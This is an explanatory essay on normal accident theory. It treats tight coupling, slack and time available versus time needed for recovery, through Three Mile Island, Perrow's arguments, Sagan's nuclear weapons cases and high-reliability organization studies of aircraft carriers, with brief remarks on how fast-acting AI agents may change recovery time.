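# Tight coupling, slack and recovery time in normal accident theory, and what AI agents change

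## What coupling, slack and recovery time mean, shown at Three Mile Island

Normal accident theory explains why certain technical systems have serious accidents even when competent, careful people run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He traced such accidents to two properties of these systems: their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, and a disturbance in one part can reach the others before anyone can stop it. Perrow and others have since applied the theory to aircraft, hospitals, financial markets and software.

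AI agents, a newer case, are AI systems that pursue tasks by taking actions through tools, with few or no human approvals between steps. An agent can take many actions while a person is still reading about the first, and agents often work through connected systems. This raises the question of whether they remove the time people have to notice and undo mistakes. The answer depends on which time is meant, and Three Mile Island is a useful case for working that out because investigators timed the accident closely.

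### The accident

The plant's second reactor, Unit 2, had two loops of water. Water in the first loop, the coolant, carried heat from the reactor core to the steam generators. There the heat boiled water in the second loop, the feedwater, into steam, which drove the turbine and carried the heat away. The pressurizer, a tank on the first loop with steam above water, kept the coolant under pressure. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the plant had no gauge for the water level over the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer.

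The President's Commission that investigated the accident reconstructed the night from plant data and testimony. At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on March 28, with the reactor at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps began to stop, probably because water had leaked into the air system that worked some valves in the feedwater line, as it had at least twice before. The coolant heated up and expanded, its pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the fission, but radioactive material already in the fuel kept decaying and producing about 6 percent of the former heat.

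Five seconds later the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the power that opened the valve had gone off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut. Meanwhile the emergency feedwater pumps had started, but a closed valve on each of their two lines kept the water from the steam generators. Two lights on the panel showed that these valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

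Coolant was now escaping through the top of the pressurizer while the water level inside it rose. About two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and pushed some 1,000 gallons a minute into the first loop. The operators had learned in training to keep that loop from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because pressure is then hard to control. They saw the rising level and concluded that they had too much water. At about 4:05 they shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. A minute later, steam bubbles began to form in the reactor and pushed more water into the pressurizer. The level rose again, and the crew began to drain off coolant.

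Some evidence contradicted the crew's diagnosis. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, above the 200°F that one emergency procedure gave as the sign of an open valve. But a slight leak had kept that pipe hot for some time, so the crew discounted the reading. At 4:11 an alarm indicated water on the floor of the containment building, but about a hundred alarms had gone off in the first minutes. One operator, Craig Faust, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at 4:45 and found a high pressurizer level with low pressure, a combination he had never seen. Soon after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The crew followed its training and shut off two of them at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. By about 6:00 the metal tubes around some of the fuel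 had ruptured.

At 6:22, 2 hours and 22 minutes into the accident, someone closed a backup valve, called the block valve, and the leak stopped. Perrow (2001), in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, credits "a fresh arrival some two hours into the accident" and says the whole core could have melted without that person's insight. The Commission was less sure. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had asked about the block valve in a telephone call shortly after 6:00. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, and also that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. The useful question may have come from someone who had not spent the night with the wrong diagnosis, or the operators may have closed the valve without diagnosing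 the problem.

Perrow counted four failures and held that the crew could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. They most naturally match the loss of feedwater, the closed emergency lines, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light in the Commission's chronology. Some mattered far more than others. Faust found and opened the emergency lines after eight minutes, and the Commission judged that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, except that it distracted the operators while they looked for the main problem.

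### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow called the first of his two properties interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect each other in unplanned, hidden or hard-to-understand ways. A system with little interactive complexity is linear. He gave eight contrasts between complex and linear systems.

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts spatially separate |
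| Common-mode connections (one component serves several others) | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |

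Indirect information contributed much to the accident at Three Mile Island. The panel light showed only whether the valve had power, and operators used the pressurizer level to judge the water level over the core. Physical closeness alone can also start an accident by connecting parts that few people would expect to affect each other, such as a coffee maker and an airliner's brakes. Collins, in *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, quotes at length an incident from Perrow's book in which a bundle of wires chafed where it passed behind a coffee maker. One wire shorted to the coffee maker, the extra current set the bundle alight, and a circuit breaker that should have opened did not. The crew could not dump fuel and landed overweight, without landing flaps or reverse thrust, and then the brakes caught fire and failed.

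The other property is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little delay, substitution or spare capacity between them. Perrow's book, as quoted in *When Accidents Are Normal*, describes this as the absence of "slack or buffer or give". Slack is spare time, people, equipment, supplies or options that can absorb a disturbance. A buffer is a store of slack between two parts, such as a stock of material, a distance or a waiting period. Perrow listed six contrasts between tight and loose coupling.

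| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| Delays in processing not possible | Processing delays possible |
| Sequences invariant | Order of sequences can change |
| Only one method to achieve the goal | Alternative methods available |
| Little slack possible in supplies, equipment, personnel | Slack in resources possible |
| Buffers and redundancies deliberate, designed in | Buffers and redundancies fortuitously available |
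| Substitutions limited and designed in | Substitutions fortuitously available |

The last two rows are about reserves that nobody planned. A tightly coupled system lacks these, even if it has plenty of safety equipment, as Three Mile Island did. Designers provide for the failures they foresee, so when an unforeseen one happens, the operators have little to improvise with. In a loosely coupled system, they can often find a substitute that works.

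AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a notice of the book from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, explains tight coupling by time alone. A process is tightly coupled if, once started, it must finish within a certain period. By that definition, hospitals are tightly coupled, while many other health care organizations are complex but not tightly coupled. Perrow's list is wider. Only its first row is about delay, though the other rows affect time indirectly, since a spare pump or a second way of doing the job gives people longer to find out what has gone wrong. Substitution appears in both his list for complexity and his list for coupling, so the two properties overlap somewhat and are harder to measure separately.

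### System accidents and component failure accidents

In a system accident, or normal accident, several failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. In a component failure accident, parts fail in an expected, understandable sequence. Perrow called system accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, though he thought they were rare and component failure accidents vastly more common.

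Perrow's examples show why he needed two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. If one part gives way, others follow, and engineers may be unable to prevent the collapse, but they can understand what is happening. This is a component failure accident, however many people it kills. An assembly line is also linear, and a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. In a chemical plant it might, because the plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one. A university is interactively complex, with many unexpected interactions that its members even value, but it is loosely coupled. Another teacher can stand in for an absent one, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision, so surprises are common but seldom spread. Perrow expected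 system accidents only where complexity and tight coupling occur together, as in a nuclear plant. Where the possible harm was also catastrophic, he concluded that society should abandon some such systems.

A large disaster is not necessarily a system accident. Perrow excluded the Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters and the Exxon Valdez oil spill because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in each.

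Three Mile Island is a less obvious example of a system accident than its place in the theory suggests. The failures certainly interacted, and the crew could not make them out. But Perrow wrote that in the quintessential system accident nobody did anything seriously wrong, and he conceded that people at all levels of the operating company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. The President's Commission found that Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clearer instructions for such an event. Perrow replied that greater effort would only have postponed an accident. He may be right, but one accident at a plant where people had not made that effort cannot establish it.

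### Time needed and time available

Collins also quotes the passage in which Perrow connects slack with recovery: a failure stays small where there is slack, "time to spare" and some other way to get things done. It is useful to state this as a comparison between two quantities. Time available runs from the start of a failure until its harm can no longer be prevented or undone. Time needed is the time it takes to notice the failure, understand it, decide, act and have the action take effect. Recovery is possible only if

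time needed < time available,

where

time needed = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + taking effect.

For the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, the stages were roughly these.

| Stage | What happened | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Alarms showed at once that something was wrong; the crew did not connect them with the relief valve | from 4:00 |
| Understanding | The crew believed that it had too much water | about 4:01 until after 6:00, if it ended then |
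| Deciding | Rogers asked about the block valve by telephone | shortly after 6:00 |
| Acting | Someone closed the block valve | 6:22 |
| Taking effect | The leak stopped, but the crew did not restart full emergency injection for almost another hour | 6:22 to about 7:20 |

The boundaries between the stages are imprecise, and if Frederick's second account is correct, the crew skipped the understanding stage. Even so, the crew spent nearly all of the time working from the wrong diagnosis and very little of it closing the valve. Closing the valve did not replace the water already lost. The top of the core was above water by 6:15, and as much as two-thirds of the core's 12-foot height may have been uncovered by 6:48.

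The first fuel tubes had ruptured by about 6:00, so the crew had at most two hours to save the fuel, and probably less, since the damage must have become unavoidable some time before it happened. The crew needed more time than it had: at least 2 hours and 22 minutes, or well over three hours counting until the emergency water was running again. The time available also depends partly on what people do while they are still confused. This crew had created its own deadline earlier, since the Commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency pumps on, the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience for the company.

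Two hours is a long time for a system that serves as the standard example of tight coupling. Tight coupling mostly reduces the time available, since the reactor kept producing decay heat and losing coolant. Interactive complexity mostly increases the time needed, because it makes failures hard to notice and harder to understand. Operators can therefore run out of time even when a system fails quite slowly.

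In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The President's Commission recounted that the pressurizer level rose while pressure fell, and that the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection, much as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. But the block valve was shut after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. The time needed was about a seventh of what it was at Three Mile Island. The time available was presumably longer, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and had less heat to remove. Both differences favored the Davis-Besse crew, so we cannot tell from these two cases which one prevented serious consequences.

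The time available for recovery also depends on the harm in question, so recovery can fail for one harm and succeed for another in the same accident. At Three Mile Island, time ran out to prevent damage to the fuel, but there was still time to protect the people living nearby because the containment building held. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray.

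### Restoration time

People also use "recovery time" to mean the time it takes to return to normal service after the harm has occurred. This is restoration time, and it has no fixed relation to time available. According to the NRC's chronology of the cleanup, workers first entered the reactor building in July 1980 and removed fuel from October 1985 to January 1990. Monitored storage began in December 1993. Unit 2 never produced power again, so strictly speaking it was never restored.

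A short restoration time also doesn't show that anyone could have prevented or undone the harm. If a faulty program sends a large payment to the wrong account, engineers might have the payment system working normally again ten minutes later and still be unable to get the money back.

AI agents could change either the time available to recover from an error or the time needed to notice it. An agent that deletes a database in a few seconds may leave a person too little time to notice that anything has happened. But if a backup exists, the deletion may remain reversible for weeks, and monitoring software might detect it sooner than any person would.

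## Perrow's case that accidents in some systems cannot be prevented

The crew at Three Mile Island ran out of time. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow argued that such accidents were bound to happen at some plant at some time, even at the best plants. His argument has four steps.

1. Every part of a system can fail.
2. In an interactively complex system, some failures will combine in ways that no designer, procedure or training course anticipated.
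3. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.
4. So a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident of this kind, and trying harder cannot rule it out.

### The premises

Perrow used "part" broadly, to cover design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment (Perrow 1999, the second edition of *Normal Accidents*). Few people would dispute that all of these fail. In his 1981 article he reported that ammonia plants, a mature branch of the chemical industry, averaged 10 or 11 shutdowns a year and a fire every 11 months. Operators at Three Mile Island testified that they expected to find one or two of the plant's one or two thousand valves in the wrong position for no good reason.

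The premise about unforeseen combinations is harder to establish, and Perrow relied mostly on cases. In one, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door, heard explosions and retreated, believing that the oil was still producing explosive gas. The explosions were actually three small, empty gas tanks, stored behind the door, bursting in the heat. Perrow saw little use in a rule against storing tanks there, since nobody can know where the next fire will be.

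The number of ways parts can combine gives Perrow's argument some support. Two thousand valves form almost 2 million pairs and about 1.3 billion groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can check them all. Perrow also noted that nuclear operators trained only for accidents the designers had anticipated, which usually had a single major cause.

Perrow compared how quickly the steam generators in different reactor designs could boil dry after losing feedwater. In a Babcock & Wilcox reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, it could take two or three minutes. He gave 15 minutes for one rival design and 30 for another. The Babcock & Wilcox design had a commercial advantage, because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped.

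### What "normal" means

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow uses "normal" to describe the kind of system, not how often accidents happen. He compares these accidents to death, which is normal for us although "we only do it once".

Perrow's view of how often system accidents happen changed. In 1981 he called them "infrequent, but far from rare", while in the book he calls them "uncommon, even rare". In 1981 he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power and expected about sixteen more in the next five years, which he equated with 400 years of operation by a single plant. That is one per 25 plant-years, including near accidents.

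Under Perrow's theory, the chance that at least one major accident has happened must grow as the years pass, but the chance in any single year need not rise. AHRQ reads the theory as saying that a major accident becomes more probable over time, whatever people do about safety, which is true only of the cumulative chance.

### The four cells

Perrow placed some two dozen systems on a chart with interactions on one axis and coupling on the other. These are most of them.

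| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport, airways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, gene splicing, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, mining, research firms, welfare agencies |

Dams are linear and tightly coupled. Even when nobody can stop a collapse, people can escape if they are warned. *Accidents, Normal* contrasts the Vaiont disaster in Italy, which came without warning and killed 3,000 people, with the failure of the Teton dam in the United States, where few people died because they had a few hours' warning.

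The post office is linear and loosely coupled. If a sorting machine breaks down, the cause is plain and the letters can wait.

Mining is loosely coupled, and its interactions are somewhat more complex than linear. Gas moves through shafts and tunnels in ways nobody can fully predict. But when something fails, miners can usually seal off the affected area and work elsewhere.

Military early warning is both complex and tightly coupled. In June 1980 the computers at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, reported a Soviet attack. NORAD's equipment continuously sent command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty 46-cent chip had changed the zero to a two. NORAD had no monitor that showed what it was sending, much as the operators at Three Mile Island could not see the position of their relief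 valve. Three days later the alarm recurred and bomber crews started their engines, but within three minutes officers had established that it was false, because neither the satellites nor the radars had detected a launch. *More Will Be Worse*, the political scientist Scott Sagan's side of a published debate about the spread of nuclear weapons, puts the warning time in that period at less than ten minutes. So people recovered in time in one of Perrow's most dangerous systems, because they had independent and fairly direct information.

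Perrow placed the systems by judgment and warned that both properties are matters of degree. A separate question is whether anyone can measure them well enough to test the theory.

### Why the usual remedies fail

Safety devices added in response to accidents can cause new ones, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. The standard example is the Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan, whose reactor was cooled by liquid sodium. Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016) reports that someone worried late in the design that molten fuel from a meltdown might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers added metal guides to spread the fuel out and covered them with zirconium liners to protect them from the heat. In 1966 two of the six liners came loose, and the sodium carried them up against the underside of the core. The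 Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* reports that they blocked about 97 percent of the flow through two fuel assemblies. This caused a partial meltdown, in which nearly 40 percent of one assembly and about 25 percent of the other melted.

Fermi is a much weaker example of an accident that nobody could have prevented. Lochbaum argues that the designers could have avoided it by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose. The operators also had time to respond. Instruments showed unusually hot sodium leaving some fuel assemblies in June and still hotter sodium in August. The operators suspected the instruments, moved four assemblies to check, and restarted the reactor in October. The fuel melted the next day. The safety device did create an unplanned interaction, but four months passed between the first sign and the shutdown, which is too long for the system to count as tightly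 coupled.

Backups raise a similar problem. Perrow cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who thought that redundant components were the main defense against common-mode failures and also their main source. In a common-mode failure, several parts fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. Suppose that each of two backups fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if a shared flaw disables both one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both is

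0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0011,

or eleven times as high. A third backup with the same flaw lowers this only to about 0.0010. If the added complexity also raises the chance of a shared flaw to 2 in 1,000, the plant is worse off with three backups than with two. Perrow's objection therefore holds where shared causes already dominate, and not for every backup. Redundancy isn't the only remedy engineers have, either, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* calls his theory unnecessarily pessimistic.

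Perrow also found warnings and new instructions unreliable as safeguards. After the 1977 accident at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Kelley wrote a memo suggesting the company warn operators against cutting the emergency injection too early. By Perrow's count, the memo circulated for nineteen months, and the company sent it to the plants only after Three Mile Island. The President's Commission saw a failure of communication, but Perrow thought the staff had done their jobs and the memo became important only in hindsight, since utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year. The new instructions proved dangerous at another plant within months, and a revision moved back toward the old ones. Perrow also noticed that slack between the plants, the vendors and the regulator protected each from the others' troubles but made it harder for warnings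 to get through.

### The centralization dilemma

Perrow thought that better organization could not solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of organization. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast in a fixed order and only people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity requires local discretion, because only operators close to a small failure can make sense of an unexpected interaction. By this reasoning, a dam can be run by central control, and a university can leave most decisions to its departments. A nuclear plant has both properties, so it needs operators who obey at once but also ignore the manual when it doesn't fit. Perrow wrote that "we could not find a way to have both". He found that risky systems usually erred toward central control, which designers and managers tend to prefer.

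Perrow's own material includes a partial exception. In some chemical plants, operators overrode the central automatic controls, isolated parts of the plant and shut them down by hand. Perrow expected this mixture to be expensive and a continual problem, but he admitted that he did not know the industry well. His encyclopedia article calls the combination "difficult, and perhaps impossible". Accidents would be unavoidable only if the combination were impossible, and he did not prove that it is.

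### Production pressure

The wreck of the tanker Torrey Canyon in 1967 shows how commercial pressure reduces slack. The captain had to catch high water at a Welsh port or wait five days for the next suitable tide, and he needed four hours beforehand to raise the ship two inches by shifting cargo between tanks. To save about six hours, he took a passage through the Scilly Islands at full speed. Fishing boats delayed his last turn. When he ordered the helm hard over, nothing happened, because he had left it on automatic. The ship lost 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow concluded that the pressure had brought the ship closer to hazards and reduced its slack, which moved it toward the complex, tightly coupled cell. A system's place on the chart therefore depends partly on how people run it.

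People can also use up the slack that a safety device gives them. Collins recounts Perrow's "radar assisted collisions", in which ships that had once stopped or crept through fog began to speed through it when they had radar, and ran into other ships doing the same. Still, owners and regulators can relieve production pressure, whereas they cannot eliminate the possibility of an unforeseen interaction. Perrow blamed production pressure mainly for preventable accidents, and for increasing the number of small failures that might one day interact.

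### Sagan's evidence from nuclear weapons

Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used near-accidents with US nuclear weapons to compare Perrow's theory with the rival view that good organization can keep hazardous technology extremely safe. Sagan found that Perrow's theory fitted better, and added two reasons for pessimism. One is that large organizations have limited rationality. They follow routines, settle for the first acceptable option and look for problems where they have found them before. The other is that units within an organization pursue their own interests, including budgets, careers and reputations. Leaders therefore tend to blame operators for accidents, and operators have good reason not to report them.

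*More Will Be Worse* gives examples from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a California base, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. Nobody responsible considered how the launch might look to Soviet intelligence. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them on their own authority, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher commanders. On October 28, NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa. A radar operator had inserted a test tape, which officers discovered only after no explosion occurred. According to Sagan, the military did not change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents.

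His example of harmful redundancy comes from Thule, Greenland, where the United States had an early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, commanders would not know whether the link had failed or an attack had begun, so NORAD installed sensors that would detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own confirmation and kept a B-52 bomber, armed with thermonuclear weapons, circling overhead to observe the base. If the bomber had crashed and a weapon had detonated, the explosion would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack, so the backup could have produced the false warning it was meant to prevent. Nobody at the Pentagon or the air command's headquarters had imagined this.

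Sagan (2004) extended the argument to guards, warning in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, summarizes three hypotheses about how this happens: the extra guards may introduce a common-mode error, each guard may leave the work to others, or the organization may feel safe enough to take more risks. A simulation in the same paper supported two of the three. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance and so do not behave like redundant technical components. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that this sort of redundancy has little relevance to nuclear security, and preferred an approach based on risk analysis.

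The main difficulty for Sagan is that, as Rowan points out in *A Perfect Record*, no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident or been launched by accident or without authority. Near-accidents can support either side. In 1961 a B-52 dropped two bombs over North Carolina, and one began its detonation sequence. According to Borrie (2014) in *A Limit to Safety*, a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion after every other safety system had failed. An optimist can answer that this is why weapons have several safety systems. In a passage quoted by Milan in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the military had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He concluded that the burden of proof should fall on those who believe nuclear weapons can be managed safely indefinitely. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't show that an accident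 will happen.

### What Perrow conceded

Perrow did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or Challenger as system accidents, so the best-known disasters of the years after his book do not directly support its central claim. Bhopal also led him to concede that hundreds of chemical plants had been capable of such a disaster for decades, yet only one had occurred. A catastrophe requires a large amount of toxic or explosive material, the right wind or a spark, people nearby who have no warning, and a poor emergency response. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, and in each some other condition was missing. In 1974 an explosion devastated the chemical plant at Flixborough, England, and part of the nearby town, but it happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in. Luck largely protected these communities, which is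 a poor reason for confidence, but the cases show that an unpreventable accident need not be a catastrophe.

He also accepted that systems can become less complex or less tightly coupled. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. Jet engines are more linear than the piston engines they replaced. Perrow wrote that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had changed, and that nuclear plants might do so in time. At the start of 2000, many computers failed to handle the new date, but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He now thought his theory best suited single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely linked to others.

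### Does "inevitable" follow?

Suppose that the premises give a system some constant chance *p* of a system accident each year. The chance of at least one accident in *N* years is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, this comes to 33 percent over 400 plant-years and 98 percent over 4,000. It approaches certainty as *N* grows, and in that sense the accident is inevitable. But this assumes that *p* stays above some fixed level. If the chance starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every year, the total over all future years remains below 1 in 500. Perrow's remarks about air traffic control imply that *p* can fall a good deal. His premises do not establish how far, and they support only the weaker conclusion that nobody can reduce the chance to zero or prove that they have done so. His argument does not supply the numbers needed to judge whether an accident is likely within a particular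 plant's working life.

Perrow's case also depends heavily on such accidents being unforeseeable, but somebody had foreseen the one at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described its dynamics in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977, sixteen months beforehand. Perrow's best reply is that an organization cannot tell which of its thousands of warnings matters. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the limits of organizations, and better ways of sorting warnings could weaken it.

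Hopkins goes further in *The limits of normal accident theory*, arguing that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are badly defined and that it seems wrong in some crucial respects. He also objects that explanations based on group interests and power replace the theory rather than expand it. This objection seems right about much of Sagan's evidence. Officers could also hide a violation in a loosely coupled organization, so the Montana case provides little evidence about coupling. Thule is a better example, because the danger came from how the radar, sensors and bomber would have interacted.

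### Perrow's policy conclusion

Perrow wanted society to judge a system by its proneness to accidents, the catastrophe it could cause, and the alternatives to it. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He would have kept improving systems with larger benefits or smaller possible catastrophes, while accepting that some accidents would still occur. He gave the most weight to risks to future generations, less to risks to users and bystanders, and the least to risks to operators.

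The case for abandoning a system doesn't require accidents to be strictly inevitable. If an accident could kill 100,000 people at once, the figure Perrow used for nuclear power, even a small chance of one may be too much where there are other ways to do the job. In 1981 he argued that nuclear power had such alternatives, because nuclear plants produced about 12 percent of US electricity and non-nuclear plants had more than twice that much spare capacity outside peak hours. The argument then depends on how large the chance is and what the alternatives cost, which people can dispute without settling whether accidents are "normal".

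His later proposals were less drastic. He wanted operators of risky systems to bear the full cost of their accidents. He also wanted smaller plants, farther from cities, with more linear and more loosely coupled designs. He accepted that this would reduce efficiency somewhat, and noted that Canadian reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. But some coupling could be loosened with little loss. Pools of spent fuel sat on top of nuclear power plants, where a power failure or a malfunction could trigger an accident, and Perrow saw no engineering need to keep them there.

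## The high-reliability case that organizations can keep slack in fast, hazardous work

Perrow doubted that any organization could combine strict central control with local discretion. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that seemed to do so. The group's founders were the political scientist Todd La Porte, the organizational psychologist Karlene Roberts, and Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training. Paul Schulman, who studied public administration, and the psychologist Karl Weick also worked with them. They used the term high-reliability organization (HRO) for one that runs hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious failures than the hazards would suggest. In their view, technology only partly determines how much slack a system has, and people can create and keep some even in fast work.

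### The field studies

The group chose its sites because they already performed well. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) lists the original three: the federal air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Pacific Gas and Electric Company in California, and peacetime flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the USS Enterprise and the USS Carl Vinson. The group later added Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

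The researchers followed the carriers for three years and went to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned in the tower how crews launch and recover aircraft. At Diablo Canyon, a team had nearly complete access from early fall 1989. La Porte and Thomas (1993) report in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* that the team spent more than 100 person-days there over six months, at all hours, and interviewed everyone from control operators to senior managers. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires had little value early in the project because the researchers did not yet know enough about such places to ask good questions. Bourrier notes that the group published few other details of its methods.

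The carriers were the most extreme case. A senior officer told the researchers to imagine San Francisco's airport with one short, rocking runway, aircraft landing and taking off at the same time, live bombs lying around, and a crew of 20-year-olds. About half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew was replaced about every forty months.

### One carrier landing

An aircraft lands on a carrier by catching a steel cable on the deck with a hook under its tail. Arresting engines below deck let the cable run out and bring the aircraft to a stop. Crews must set these engines for the weight of each incoming aircraft. The cable can pull the hook out if the setting is too heavy, and the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea if it is too light. Nobody has time to change the setting once the hook has caught, so people must find any mistake before then.

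*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how an aircraft carrier's crew sets the arresting gear for a landing. Someone identifies the approaching aircraft and its weight. Four teams in separate compartments set the gear's four engines by hand, and people repeat the settings in the control tower and at the station of the landing signal officer, who guides the pilot from the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the words but react almost instantly to anything outside the routine. If one of them hears the wrong weight while the aircraft is still some way off, the team can reset the engine.

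If it is too late for that, the landing signal officer can wave the aircraft off, and the pilot climbs away and comes around again. Even after the wheels touch the deck, an aircraft whose hook misses every cable can take off again, because Navy pilots go to full power on landing. Each extra circuit uses fuel, however, and a pilot who keeps missing will need a tanker aircraft or an airfield ashore. Only the last few seconds of a landing are therefore as tightly coupled as the whole operation looks.

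The four separate teams also protect against common-mode failure. One team's mistake affects one engine. All four settings can be wrong together only if the tower gives the wrong order, and the ship has several more independent checks on that order.

In April 1987, the Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing. That represents about a million engine settings, and no recorded mistake in any of them had cost the ship an aircraft. This is less remarkable than it sounds. Experienced officers and chiefs estimated that six or seven such serious errors had occurred in the whole fleet in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million settings. At that rate, the chance that a ship gets through a million settings without a loss is

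(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

An ordinary carrier thus had more than a one in three chance of the same clean record. The low rate across the fleet is more impressive, though it is based on people's memories. The Navy also kept no record of wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody can calculate how many accidents the listeners prevented.

### Spare people, equipment and time

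A carrier has little room for ordinary slack. It carries as many aircraft and spare parts as possible so that it can keep fighting when some are damaged or under repair. The spare aircraft give the commander more options, but the aircraft and parts crowd the deck and limit the deck crew's options. The crew plans where to park aircraft on a scale model. One of the researchers tried this and jammed the model deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard. Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged that moving aircraft would be much less dangerous with fewer aircraft and parts on board.

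The Navy cannot simply add more people at sea either, so it gets its reserves from the people already on board. Some units normally work below capacity and can take over another unit's tasks if that unit fails. Most officers and many senior enlisted sailors can also do several jobs besides their own. The ship has no second Combat Direction Center, the room from which officers direct the fighting, but each of the center's tasks has a backup somewhere. Control of the fighter aircraft, for instance, can pass to a radar plane or another ship. Roberts adds that carriers used twenty kinds of communication device, some of which needed no outside power, and a "buddy system" in which a second crew member watched the first.

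Air traffic controllers use a simpler buffer, distance. Rochlin and colleagues mention a fixed rule that keeps aircraft five miles apart. An aircraft flying at 450 miles an hour takes 40 seconds to cover five miles, so the rule gives controllers and pilots some time to correct a mistake. Controllers deliberately stay far from the limits of what is possible, while carrier crews work close to them.

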